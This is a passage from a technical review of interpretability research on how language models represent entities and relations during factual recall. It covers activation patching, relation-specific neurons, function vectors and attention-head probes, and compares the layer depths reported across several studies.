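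The first intervention, *lock*, copies the entity's vectors from one layer into all later layers. The model then stops processing the entity but processes the rest of the prompt as usual, with access to the locked vectors. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", locking Merkel's vectors at too early a layer makes the model give a generic continuation such as "The". The earliest layer at which they can be locked with the model still answering "German" is where processing of the entity can stop.

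The second, *isolate*, tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough. It uses a second run with a different entity, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". Suppose the chosen layers are 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives Merkel's raw embedding, and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. In all the other layers up to 8, the entity's positions hold activations from the Gates run. If the model still outputs "German", the information about Merkel behind that answer came from layers 4 and 8.

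To choose the layers, Hochman and colleagues used a greedy search, meaning that it takes the largest possible step each time without looking ahead:

1. Start with the entity's embedding and feed it directly into the highest layer that still leads to the right answer. In their illustration, jumping to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 produces "German".
2. From that layer's output, again make the longest jump that works, in this case to layer 8.
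3. Stop when locking the latest output gives the right answer, or at the end point that the lock operation found.

They call the resulting set of layers a minimal path because removing any of its layers should break the path, though it may not be the shortest one. To find an alternative path, they repeated the search without the early end point, so the search could jump as far as the last layer.

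They did this for 2,000 prompts per model, each with a one-token answer that the model gets right. Path lengths in the table count the embedding as a step.

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary path: average end layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Primary path: average length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
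| Alternative path: average end layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Alternative path: average length | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The model therefore doesn't look up Merkel's mother tongue in a single layer, but the evidence for gaps between the layers it uses is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In Llama, the average primary path covers about 5.6 layers, counting layer 0, and uses 4.9 of them. Two thirds of the paths have no gap. In Qwen, the average primary path uses about seven of the first nine layers. The alternative paths have much larger gaps.

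When locking puts the end of the path at layer 5, it shows that the entity's own positions need no more processing. Hochman and colleagues interpret the end of the path more strongly, as the point at which the attribute is fully available. But the later layers still run at the other tokens, including the last one, and could derive "German" from a vector that identifies Merkel well but doesn't yet contain her mother tongue.

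The model also does not seem to need a readable name for an entity before it can retrieve a fact about it. Hochman and colleagues inserted the entity's vectors into a separate prompt designed to make the model write out the entity's full name. This worked at one or more layers for only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The prompt may miss identities that the model holds in another form, but the result gives little support to the idea that the model always identifies the entity before adding facts.

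### Many routes to one representation

For about 80% of facts, Hochman and colleagues found two different paths, or sets of layers, that each produce the right answer. In about a third of prompts (35.4% for Llama, 32.8% for Qwen), they could even join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. This counts strongly against the weights containing a single Merkel part, located in particular layers, that every question about her relies on, because every working path would then have to include those layers. The information that leads to "German" must be available from the weights of more than one combination of layers.

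An alternative path only has to differ from the primary one, so the two can share layers, including ones that hold something essential. Hochman and colleagues also acknowledge that the deeper layers may play no such role in a normal run and may be leftovers from training. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When they filled the skipped layers with Merkel's most recent vector instead of Gates's, path lengths hardly changed, but the average alternative path ended at layer 17.7 in Llama and 20.9 in Qwen. However, a greedy search misses many combinations, so there could easily be more redundancy than they found.

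Even if the weights contain redundant paths for building a representation of Merkel, the finished representation may still be separable, meaning that we can remove or exchange it in the activations. All the paths begin with the same embedding and operate at the entity's tokens. When Hochman and colleagues let a path finish and then overwrote the entity's vectors with Gates's, the model failed to give the right answer in at least 94% of cases for both primary and alternative paths, so the answer still depends on the representation, whichever path built it.

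This also helps explain why Deng and colleagues' ablations were clean despite the redundancy. Removing the China features at many depths would block every route at once, but removing a single middle layer's contribution might leave some routes open.

The finished representation consists of more than one vector, however. Hochman and colleagues put the finished Merkel vector in all the layers above the path and Gates's activations in every earlier layer. Llama then failed on 44.5% of primary paths and Qwen on 56.1%. For many facts, other tokens evidently need information from the entity's earlier layers too. In half of Llama's primary paths, at least one layer had to pass information about the entity directly to later tokens, and about 15% of all paths required this as early as layer 0. Swapping entities by replacing the vector at only one depth may therefore fail even if the entity is separable.

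A useful further test would compare the vectors at the ends of the primary and alternative paths. If the vectors are similar, the paths lead to one shared representation of the entity. If they differ a lot but produce the same answer, "the Merkel representation" refers to several states that the rest of the network can use equally well.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

Even if an entity's representation can be separated from the relation, the attributes within it may not be separable from one another. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether they are. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each of its 3,552 cities, it includes the country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

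In one of their examples, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researchers replace part of the vector at "Paris" with the corresponding part from "Tokyo is a large city". If the model answers "Asia", that part carries the continent. They make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". If R is a matrix whose rows are the directions to be replaced, the new vector is

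h_new = h_Paris + Rᵀ(R · h_Tokyo − R · h_Paris)

which changes the vector only along those directions. Their best method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), learns the directions from many examples, rewarding changes to the chosen attribute and penalising changes to the others.

The *Cause* score is the percentage of replacements that change the chosen attribute as intended, and the *Iso* score is the percentage that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score is their average, so doing nothing would score 50 (0 for Cause and 100 for Iso). On Llama 2 7B, MDAS scored 60.1 on entities unseen in training and 65.6 on unseen prompts, only about 10 and 16 points better than doing nothing. Replacing the whole vector scored about 40. Sparse autoencoder features scored 48.6 and 46.8, slightly worse than doing nothing.

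That last result is consistent with that of Deng and colleagues, because they used features to replace a whole country, which is easier than changing one attribute and keeping the rest. But it is a reason to doubt that such features divide an entity neatly into its attributes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *MIB*, a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, that sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons at isolating the variables in a task, while supervised alignment search did best.

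Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. Huang and colleagues could change a city's language independently of its continent, but not its country independently of its language. Latitude and longitude were also entangled. The model may work out the language from the country, so changing the country would also change the language. A failure to separate two attributes could therefore come from how later layers use them, even if the entity's vector stores them separately.

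A follow-up, *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), obtained much higher scores. It trained a second network to choose both the tokens and the directions to change. On Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 and MDAS averaged 76.0. For cities, HyperDAS changed the intended attribute 71% of the time and left the other attributes unchanged 94% of the time.

Sun and colleagues warn that a method this flexible may insert new information into the model instead of finding information already there. For names with three tokens, their best version usually took the attribute from the last token but wrote it into the second-last, which is odd if the attribute has one location. When they encouraged the method to read and write in the same place, the average fell to 76.9. I trust the results for cities more, because they held up and most of the drop came from verbs.

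These results favour the selector view over the view that an entity's vector is just a label for later layers to look up. The sentence "Tokyo is a large city" does not mention continents or languages, yet the vector at "Tokyo" contains something that can change the continent without changing the language. However, some pairs of attributes separate too poorly for all attributes to be stored in independent slots.

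In both studies, the attributes were most separable at about layer 15 or 16, well after Hochman and colleagues' primary paths end in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because an early vector is enough for the rest of the network to answer one question, while separate attributes take longer to form. The prompts also differ. Most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts state the relation before the entity, so the model could focus on the one attribute it needs.

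### The same entity in different years

Some facts about an entity change over time. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should be completed with Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used such facts to test whether the entity's representation changes with its context. They call the year a temporal anchor.

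The study tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families, on questions of the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". It included only entities and relations for which the model gave correct and different answers for at least two separate years. Five worked examples came before each question, and none used that question's year, entity or relation.

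The main experiment patched the vector at the last token of the name from one year's prompt into another's, for example moving Ronaldo's 2010 vector into the 2020 prompt. This raised the score for the first year's answer, lowered the score for the second year's, and barely changed the scores for answers from other years. The effect was largest in the middle layers. The relation comes after the name and the examples don't reveal it, so the year had already changed what the model held about the entity before the model could tell which question was coming.

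Most of the change in the vector is specific to the entity, rather than a general marker for 2010 that is the same for every entity. Niwa and colleagues tested this by estimating such a marker from other entities' vectors and adding it to the original vector, while blocking the model from reading the year anywhere else. The marker recovered at most 10% of the difference between the two years' runs, compared with 24% to 38% for the entity's true vector.

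The model also uses the year without going through the entity. From the middle layers onwards, the last token of the prompt attends directly to the year, and MLPs in the upper layers turn this into a preference for one answer. Niwa and colleagues measured the gain from each route alone. In three of the models, the two gains added up to within 5% of the gain from both routes together, and in the DeepSeek model to within 7%. Weakening the route through the entity did not strengthen the direct route, so there was no sign that the direct route acts as a backup.

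Each route's contribution depends on the relation. The entity's route supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for political and other positions held, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

This complicates the idea of an entity component that stays the same wherever the entity appears. Deng and colleagues' China component was stable across questions, but nothing in their prompts would change the facts about China. If we move Ronaldo's vector from a sentence about 2010 to one about 2020, we also move some information about the year, so the vector is closer to "Ronaldo in 2010" than to Ronaldo in general. For sports teams, where the direct route matters more, the last token also retains much of its own information about the original year, so exchanging the entity vector may only partly change the answer.

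The route through the entity works only if the year comes before the name. In "Cristiano Ronaldo, in 2010, played for", the model has to bring in the year at a token after the name. Niwa and colleagues did not test this order because such sentences are rare in English and any difference might have been due to the unusual wording.

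## How a model represents a relation

The vector at "China" can hold the country's capital, currency and language at once, so something else in the network must select the answer. Deng and colleagues' relation components may do this, though removing the currency component left most of the probability on "Yuan". Other researchers have looked for relations in individual MLP neurons, in the vector at the last token of the prompt and in the outputs of attention heads.

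### Neurons that respond to one relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for MLP neurons that respond to a relation regardless of which entity the prompt names. They studied 12 relations, such as a company's CEO, a landmark's country and a star's constellation, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model family from 2023. For each relation, they set aside 50 facts for testing, turned the rest into prompts like "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

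Next they scored how well each neuron tells one relation from the rest. For the CEO relation, they mixed the CEO prompts with four times as many prompts about other relations, averaged the neuron's output over all the tokens of each prompt, and ranked the prompts by the result. The score is the average precision of this ranking:

AP = (1/P) · Σ (number of CEO prompts in the top k) / k

Here P is the number of CEO prompts, and the sum runs over each rank k that a CEO prompt occupies. If two out of ten prompts are about CEOs and they rank first and second, the score is (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1. If they rank first and fourth, it is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. A neuron unrelated to CEOs should score about 0.2, because CEO prompts make up a fifth of the mixture.

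For each relation, Liu and colleagues then set the 3,000 best-scoring of the 7B model's 835,584 MLP neurons to zero and tested the model on the held-out facts. No company in the test had appeared in the prompts used to find the CEO neurons, so a neuron that merely recognised NVIDIA could not explain a drop in accuracy. The answers could recur, however. Continents, for example, must appear in both sets because there are so few of them.

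Accuracy on the held-out facts fell noticeably for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The drop varied a lot. In the 7B model, switching off just 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, but the model still got about 20% of people's occupations right with 50,000 neurons off (6% of the total). With 3,000 neurons off, accuracy fell to zero only for landmarks' countries in the 13B model.

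The effect is also cumulative. Liu and colleagues found 103 test prompts that the 7B model answered correctly with the top 1,000 neurons switched off but not with the top 3,000 off. When they switched off only the extra 2,000, the model failed on 25 of these prompts. It failed on the other 78 only when both groups were off, which resembles the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found for entities. Facts that the models still recalled with all 3,000 neurons off generally appeared more often in a large public text collection, used as a substitute for Llama 2's undisclosed training data, but the difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model.

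A high score does not prove that a neuron responds to the relation itself. Only one of the 12 relations, a star's constellation, has stars as its entities, so a neuron that recognises stars would also separate that relation's prompts from the others. When Liu and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to types of entity, such as companies or landmarks, they found considerable overlap with the neurons for some matching relations, although most neurons belonged to only one of the two groups. A neuron could also respond to the wording of the prompts, such as the word "CEO", but wording can't be the whole explanation, because switching off neurons found with English prompts also lowered accuracy in most cases when the questions were in German, Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese.

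### What shared neurons mean for separate modules

Two random sets of 3,000 neurons in the 7B model would share about 11. The sets for a person's occupation and an athlete's playing position share 297, and the sets for father and mother share 2,053. The overlap between father and mother is hard to interpret because the dataset's questions about the two relations cover many of the same celebrities. A neuron that responds to those celebrities' names would score well on both relations.

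The number of neurons two relations share poorly predicts how much switching off one relation's neurons reduces accuracy on the other. Switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport greatly reduces accuracy on playing positions, but switching off the position neurons doesn't do the same to accuracy on sports. The overlap is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to compute the sport before the position.

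Removing one relation's neurons can improve accuracy on another relation. Without the CEO neurons, both models answered slightly more questions about company headquarters correctly. In the 7B model, removing the neurons for any of five other relations raised accuracy on questions about people's mothers. These effects often depend on the model. For example, removing the neurons for landmarks' countries improved answers about the landmarks' continents in the 7B model but worsened them in the 13B model.

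These results count against the strongest form of the modularity hypothesis, in which each relation's neurons could be removed without affecting other relations. A weaker version is still plausible. Average accuracy on the other relations stayed stable until Liu and colleagues had switched off between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons, so the sets are fairly specific despite their overlap. Removing 50,000 headquarters neurons brought accuracy on every relation close to zero, presumably because the larger set included neurons that the model needs to produce text at all. Two relations can also share many neurons and still have distinct representations, because the rest of the network receives a vector that depends on the pattern across all the neurons.

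### Moving a relation from one prompt to another

If the relation has a vector of its own, it should be possible to move that vector into a prompt about another entity. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried this in Mistral 7B. They used prompts that name the entity first, such as "Given France, the capital of this country is". The procedure goes like this:

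1. Run the France prompt, which the model completes with "Paris", and save the vector at the last token ("is") in every layer.
2. Run a second prompt with a different entity and relation, such as "Given Germany, the currency of this country is".
3. At the last token of the second prompt, replace the vectors from the first layer up to a chosen layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual. They still have access to the original vectors at "Germany".
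5. Record the answer, then repeat with the replacement ending one layer higher.

If the answer is "Berlin", the saved vectors transferred the relation without the entity. If it is "Paris", they also transferred information about France, or they already contained the answer. No later token reads from the last position, so of the replaced vectors, only the one at the highest layer affects the answer.

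Wang and colleagues did this for ten relations. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model produced each answer:

| Relation | Replacement ends in layers 9–17: "Berlin" / "Paris" | Replacement ends in layers 18–32: "Berlin" / "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 88.3 / 3.5 | 3.3 / 94.1 |
| Country's currency | 91.3 / 4.1 | 6.3 / 95.3 |
| Athlete's sport | 82.3 / 2.9 | 5.3 / 88.3 |
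| Product's company | 82.3 / 8.5 | 2.9 / 92.9 |

("Berlin" stands for the answer that combines the new relation with the original entity, and "Paris" for the answer to the saved prompt. The currency figures can add up to more than 100% because two countries may share a currency.)

So in a range of layers, the vector at the last token carries the relation but very little about the entity. This is better evidence of separability than the neuron experiments, because the vector works with an entity that was not in its original prompt. Since the prompts name the country before the relation, either the vector at "Germany" must already contain Berlin, as in the selector view, or later layers must be able to derive Berlin from that vector.

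In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted relation vectors into prompts that contained only an entity, such as "Given Germany,". For most relations, the model answered about as accurately as with the full question, and it made little difference which entity's prompt the vector came from. Accuracy was clearly lower for constellations and company CEOs.

They also inserted the vectors into ordinary questions about a different relation, so that a question about Germany's currency would produce its capital. This gave the intended answer 72% of the time for superheroes' real names, the lowest rate, and 92% for athletes' sports, the highest. These questions named the relation first, so the model processed "currency" before "Germany". The country's vector evidently still contained enough information for the model to produce the capital.

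The method is less suited to some prompts and relations. When the prompt named the relation before the entity, the gap between the layers where each begins to influence the last token became much less clear. Grammatical relations such as the past tense showed the opposite order, with the word to be changed affecting the last token from the first layers and the relation's influence building up gradually. A "past tense" vector extracted in the same way would therefore also encode the original verb.

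### Relations the model infers from examples

A prompt can also convey a relation without naming it. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a capable model answers "dirty". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry the information that the task is to find opposites to the last token.

For each task, they computed the average output of every head at the last token of prompts like this one. They then shuffled the examples so that they no longer followed any rule, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer. GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the highest scores averaged over all tasks. The function vector for a task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

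v_t = Σ ā_h,t

where ā_h,t is the average output of head h on that task and the sum runs over the ten heads. They tested it by adding it to the last token's vector at layer 9 of a prompt with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 100 heads and a later layer, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only the items that the model could answer when it had ten examples.

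The selected heads matter more than the last token's vector as a whole. Adding the average of the whole vector instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%. Such vectors are usually called task vectors, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes them as an alternative account of how a model encodes a task. The heads can also be chosen without a search by patching. In GPT-2, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks them by how far their output on a task's prompts differs from their average output on ordinary text.

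The function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," by mentioning tulips and windmills, but with the country-capital vector it writes "you think of Amsterdam".

One might suspect that such a vector is only a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues scored the country-capital vector directly against the vocabulary, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. This fits the additive view. To test whether the list was enough, they constructed new vectors that gave the same word probabilities, matching either the top 100 words or the entire vocabulary. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy with each kind of vector:

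| Task | Function vector | Matches top 100 words | Matches all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83% | 58% | 29% |
| Capitalise a word | 71% | 6% | 52% |
| Antonym | 48% | 5% | 40% |
| Singular to plural | 47% | 23% | 27% |
| English to French | 45% | 5% | 42% |
| Present to past tense | 20% | 4% | 7% |

For capitals, a list of likely answers accounts for a good part of the function vector's effect, but the original vector still does better. For most of the other tasks, the top 100 words are nearly useless. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when added in late layers. If they worked only by favouring certain words, they should still work there, so they probably depend on computation in the layers after the one where they are added.

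Some function vectors can be combined by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues built a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list by taking the vector for "capital of the first country", adding the one for "copy the last item" and subtracting the one for "copy the first item". With this vector, GPT-J reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the task. But the same arithmetic gave only 7% for antonyms and 6% for French translations. Choosing an item from a list and applying a relation to it may therefore be separable for some relations but not others.

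*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted similar function vectors from newer models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The vectors were effective mainly when taken from the colon just before an answer, and in the Gemma 3 models they did not make the model perform the task without examples.

### One relation in several formats

A function vector for a relation such as "antonym" differs between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, which suggests that it does not represent the relation in general. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations from four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice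 prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

They then looked for heads whose outputs do stay similar across formats. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more alike when the two prompts shared a relation. They summed the outputs of the heads that scored best on this measure to form "concept vectors". In all four models, the top five heads for concept vectors and the top five for function vectors had no heads in common, and the top 20 for each shared at most four.

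The two kinds of vector also have different effects. In one test, a prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B normally began the French translation. An antonym vector changed its answer as follows:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English prompts | "sweet" rises by 56 points | "sweet" rises by 49 points |
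| Open-ended French prompts | beginnings of French antonyms rise | "sweet" rises by 54 points |
| Multiple-choice prompts | an opening bracket rises by 53 points | "sweet" rises by 35 points |

The function vectors thus contain the format as well as the relation. The concept vectors are closer to a pure "antonym" representation, but they had almost no effect in prompts without examples. They could strengthen a relation already in the prompt but could not introduce one.

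The heads that best encode a relation independently of format (concept-vector heads) are mostly not the ones that make the model use it (function-vector heads). This counts against the idea that a single component represents a relation, as does Elhelo and colleagues' finding that a set of neurons and heads supports a fact in only one question format. Opiełka and colleagues consider two explanations. The concept-vector heads might recognise the relation while the function-vector heads carry it out, or the concept-vector heads might be a backup that the model does not normally need.

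### Reading relations from attention heads

Popovič and Färber used linear probes to look for relation information in the attention heads of three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used sentences from FewRel, a dataset that labels the relation between two entities in each sentence, instead of fixed question templates. The model read a sentence with both entities blanked out and then had to write it out in full. The probe took its input just before the model wrote the second entity, when the model had to recall that entity.

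The probe's features are the separate contributions of the heads at that position:

contribution of head h = W_h · Σ (attention weight on token j) · (value vector at token j)

The sum runs over the current token and all earlier ones, and W_h is the matrix that converts the head's result into an addition to the residual stream. The usual attention output adds the heads' contributions together, so keeping them separate preserves which head supplied what. Popovič and Färber then used average precision, as Liu and colleagues had for neurons, to select 3,000 numbers per relation from these contributions.

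In the main test, the probe trained on five examples of each of five relations and then classified new sentences (5-way 5-shot). Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reached 91.1% with separate head contributions, 86.8% with the combined attention output and 85.9% with MLP activations. With only one example per relation, separate heads did worse than the combined output (42.8% against 58.9%), perhaps because one example per relation is too little data to choose 3,000 features well.

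Most of the information the probe could read came from words other than the first entity. When the probe had access only to what each head took from the last token of that entity, accuracy fell to 64.6%. This is still far above chance, but the entity's vector could already contain information from the blanked-out sentence, which came earlier in the prompt.

The probe identified relations more easily when they had a narrow range of possible answers. The next table shows results on Llama 3.1 8B when the probe had to distinguish all 16 relations in the test data. F1 combines the share of the probe's labels that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds.

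| Relation | Distinct answers in Wikidata | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 99% |
| Voice type of a singer | 96 | 91% |
| Sport | 2,170 | 76% |
| What a bridge or road crosses | 15,572 | 90% |
| Mother | 371,609 | 47% |
| Part of | 576,931 | 40% |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 41% |

The pattern has several possible explanations. Sentences about the narrower relations tend to use more similar words, though an analysis of the probe's errors suggested that word cues alone explained few of them. Entities joined by the broader relations are often linked in more than one way, as a mother and her son are by both "mother" and "child". The probe may also mostly detect the expected type of answer, which would make constellations easy to identify but "mother", "child" and "spouse" hard to tell apart, because the answer to each is a person. Popovič and Färber note that their correlations can't separate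 the explanations they consider.

More importantly, they did not change the head contributions to see whether the model's answers changed, so their result shows only that the relation can be decoded from the heads. Opiełka and colleagues' two sets of heads show how large the gap can be between what can be decoded and what the model uses.

### One mechanism or several

Researchers find information about a relation in neurons, vectors and heads, and this information carries over to new entities. Many relations share the same neurons and heads, so researchers do not find a separate part of the network for each relation. To the extent that relations are modular, they are most clearly separated in the activations, where a vector for "capital" can replace a vector for "currency".

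The three kinds of evidence could come from successive steps of one process. Attention heads would bring information about the relation to the last token, their outputs would add up to a relation vector there, and MLP neurons in later layers would respond to that vector. The link between heads and vectors is better supported than the link between vectors and neurons, since a function vector is by definition a sum of head outputs. Heads must also have supplied much of what Wang and colleagues transplanted, since the relation words come earlier in the prompt.

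It is less clear that the neurons belong to the same process. Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over the whole prompt, so some of their neurons may respond at the word "CEO" or at the company's name, before any relation vector has formed at the last token. The constellation relation is also puzzling, because it was the easiest for the probe to read and among the quickest to degrade when Liu and colleagues removed neurons, yet it was one of the few whose transplanted vector worked poorly. These results come from different models and prompts, so the mismatch may mean little.

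Researchers could settle much of this in a single model by inserting the capital-city vector into "Given Germany," and checking whether the capital-city neurons become active. If they do, and switching them off stops the model from answering "Berlin", the vector works through those neurons. If the model still answers "Berlin" with the neurons off, it has another way to use the vector.

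## Where in depth entities and relations appear

According to the modularity hypothesis, a network represents entities in early layers and relations in later ones. Deng and colleagues report this order in Gemma 2 2B, but others find relations in the middle layers or find that the relation arrives before the entity. Much of this disagreement disappears when we compare measurements made at the same token.

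### The depth of the components in Gemma 2 2B

Deng and colleagues extracted components for ten countries, eight of which begin in the first of the model's 26 layers. The components for all the words and verbs in their other two tasks also begin there. The components end at different depths. Those for China and "love" span nearly all the layers, while those for Nigeria and "red" are concentrated in the early to middle layers.

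The relation components are in later layers. Most of those for country facts and for translation into Spanish, French or German cover only the last quarter to half of the network. The components for verb transformations extend into earlier layers but have more of their features in the later ones.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete entities early and abstract relations later, much as later stages of the brain's visual system respond to more abstract properties of an image. Their word lists make this explanation doubtful. "You", "here", "good" and "understand" are not concrete entities, yet their components also begin in the first layer. Like "China", these words appear in the prompt, so the model has them from the start.

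Deng and colleagues also ablated the features one at a time and measured how far each ablation shifted the output, again using the KL divergence. They averaged the result for each country feature over the three relations, and the result for each relation feature over the ten countries. The country features show no common trend across layers. Later features have larger effects in the components for capital, currency, language, past tense and first letter. For translation languages and capitalisation, the earlier features have larger effects.

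These trends may indicate when the model writes a relation into the residual stream. Removing a feature at one layer also removes its contribution to later layers, unless one of them writes it again. If the model wrote a relation once and many later layers read it, removing it early should do the most damage, which matches the trend for translation languages. The opposite trend for country facts suggests that successive layers keep adding to the signal, so a late ablation removes more of it. Deng and colleagues did not test these explanations, and the trends could also arise because some layers' dictionaries capture a relation better than others.

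### Evidence for a different order

Most of the relation neurons that Liu and colleagues identified in Llama 2 lie in the middle layers. They contrast these with language-specific neurons, which earlier work found mostly in the first and last few layers. Their explanation is that the model must process the words and grammar of a question before it can respond to the relation.

In their summary of research on factual recall, Popovič and Färber place relations earlier still. In the earlier layers, information about the relation reaches the token just before the answer, and in the middle to late layers, information about the entity builds up at the entity's last token. This would be the reverse of the order in Gemma if we ignored the token positions.

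The most direct challenge comes from translation experiments in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), which tested when Llama 2 7B settles on the output language and when it settles on the word to translate. These experiments test the order of entity and relation if we treat the word as the entity and the output language as the relation, as Deng and colleagues do.

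Each prompt gave five example translations and then a new word. Dumas and colleagues ran one prompt that asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian and saved the vector at the last token after a chosen layer. They inserted it at the same layer and position in a second prompt, which asked for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. Over 200 such pairs of prompts, the typical answer depended on the layer (counting from 0):

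- At layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon".
- At layers 12 to 16, it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon".
- From about layer 17, it gave "libro", the Italian word for "book".

At layers 12 to 16, the vector carries the output language but not yet the word. Dumas and colleagues confirmed the second boundary, at layer 16, by inserting vectors saved from the first prompt into another prompt that makes the model repeat a word. They could read out the first prompt's word from layer 16 onwards.

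The gap is less clear in some other models. Dumas and colleagues repeated the test on four more models, but not on Gemma 2 2B. The stage with the new language and the old word was smaller in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which they take as a hint that these models process the language and the word closer to the same time.

### Comparing the same token positions

The table compares these results with earlier ones on the entity's own tokens. Depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, so 0% is the bottom of the network. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) studied facts in several languages.

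| Study | Model (layers) | Token position | Measurement | Entity depth | Relation depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26) | All tokens | Groups of features that fire together | From 0% for 8 of 10 countries | From about 50–75% to the top |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B (32) | Average over all tokens | Neurons that respond to one relation | – | Mostly middle layers |
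| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL (48) | Entity's last token | Layer where restoring a vector helps most | 31% | – |
| Hochman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (32), Qwen3 8B (36) | Entity's tokens | Average layer where processing of the entity can stop | 14%, 22% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B (32) | Last token | Layers where restoring a vector helps | From 50% | From 13% |
| Dumas and colleagues | Llama 2 7B (32) | Last token | Layers where a swapped vector changes the answer | From 50% (word) | From 38% (language) |
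| Fierro and colleagues | EuroLLM (42), XGLM (32) | Last token | Layers where a swapped vector changes the answer | Later layers | Middle layers |

The entity is present at its own token from the bottom of the network, and later layers add to its representation. At the last token, the relation appears first, and the entity appears around halfway through the layers. These observations are compatible because attention has to carry the entity from its own token to the last one.

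A second experiment by Dumas and colleagues demonstrates this in Llama 2 7B. They replaced the vectors at the word "lemon" with those for "book", from a chosen layer up to the top, without replacing any at the last token. The model gave the Chinese word for "book" if the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. So the answer does not require any information passed from the word to the last token before layer 15, and the word's meaning must be available at its own token by about that layer.

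Dumas and colleagues also showed that the last token reads more than a word's spelling. They averaged the vectors for the same concept from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and inserted the average in the same way. Although the average doesn't correspond to any one word, the model translated it into Chinese better than it translated a vector from a single language pair. Averaging over different example words within one language pair did not produce this improvement. The model therefore represents at least simple concepts largely independently of the input language, which also supports the separability claim. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple, picturable words and note that more complex concepts might behave differently.

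### The order at the last token

Wang and colleagues measured both the entity and the relation at the last token, using about 3,500 entity-object pairs from 22 relations. They used causal tracing, garbling either the entity or the relation words and then restoring the last token's original vectors one layer at a time. In the first four layers, restoring a vector helped in neither case. In the next twelve, it helped only when they had garbled the relation. In the last sixteen, it helped in both cases.

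Fierro and colleagues separated three things at the last token: the relation, the output language and the answer. They took the last token's vector from an English prompt and inserted it into other prompts:

1. To find the relation, they used two prompts about the same entity, such as "France's capital is" and a Spanish question about France's official language. In the middle layers, the model often answered with France's capital in Spanish. The vector had transferred the relation but not the language.
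2. To find the language, they used two prompts with the same relation but different entities. At a later stage, the model often answered correctly about the second prompt's entity, but in English. The vector now transferred the language but not the entity.
3. To find the answer, they used two English prompts that differed in both entity and relation. At first, the model applied the new relation to the old entity. In later layers, it simply gave the first prompt's answer.

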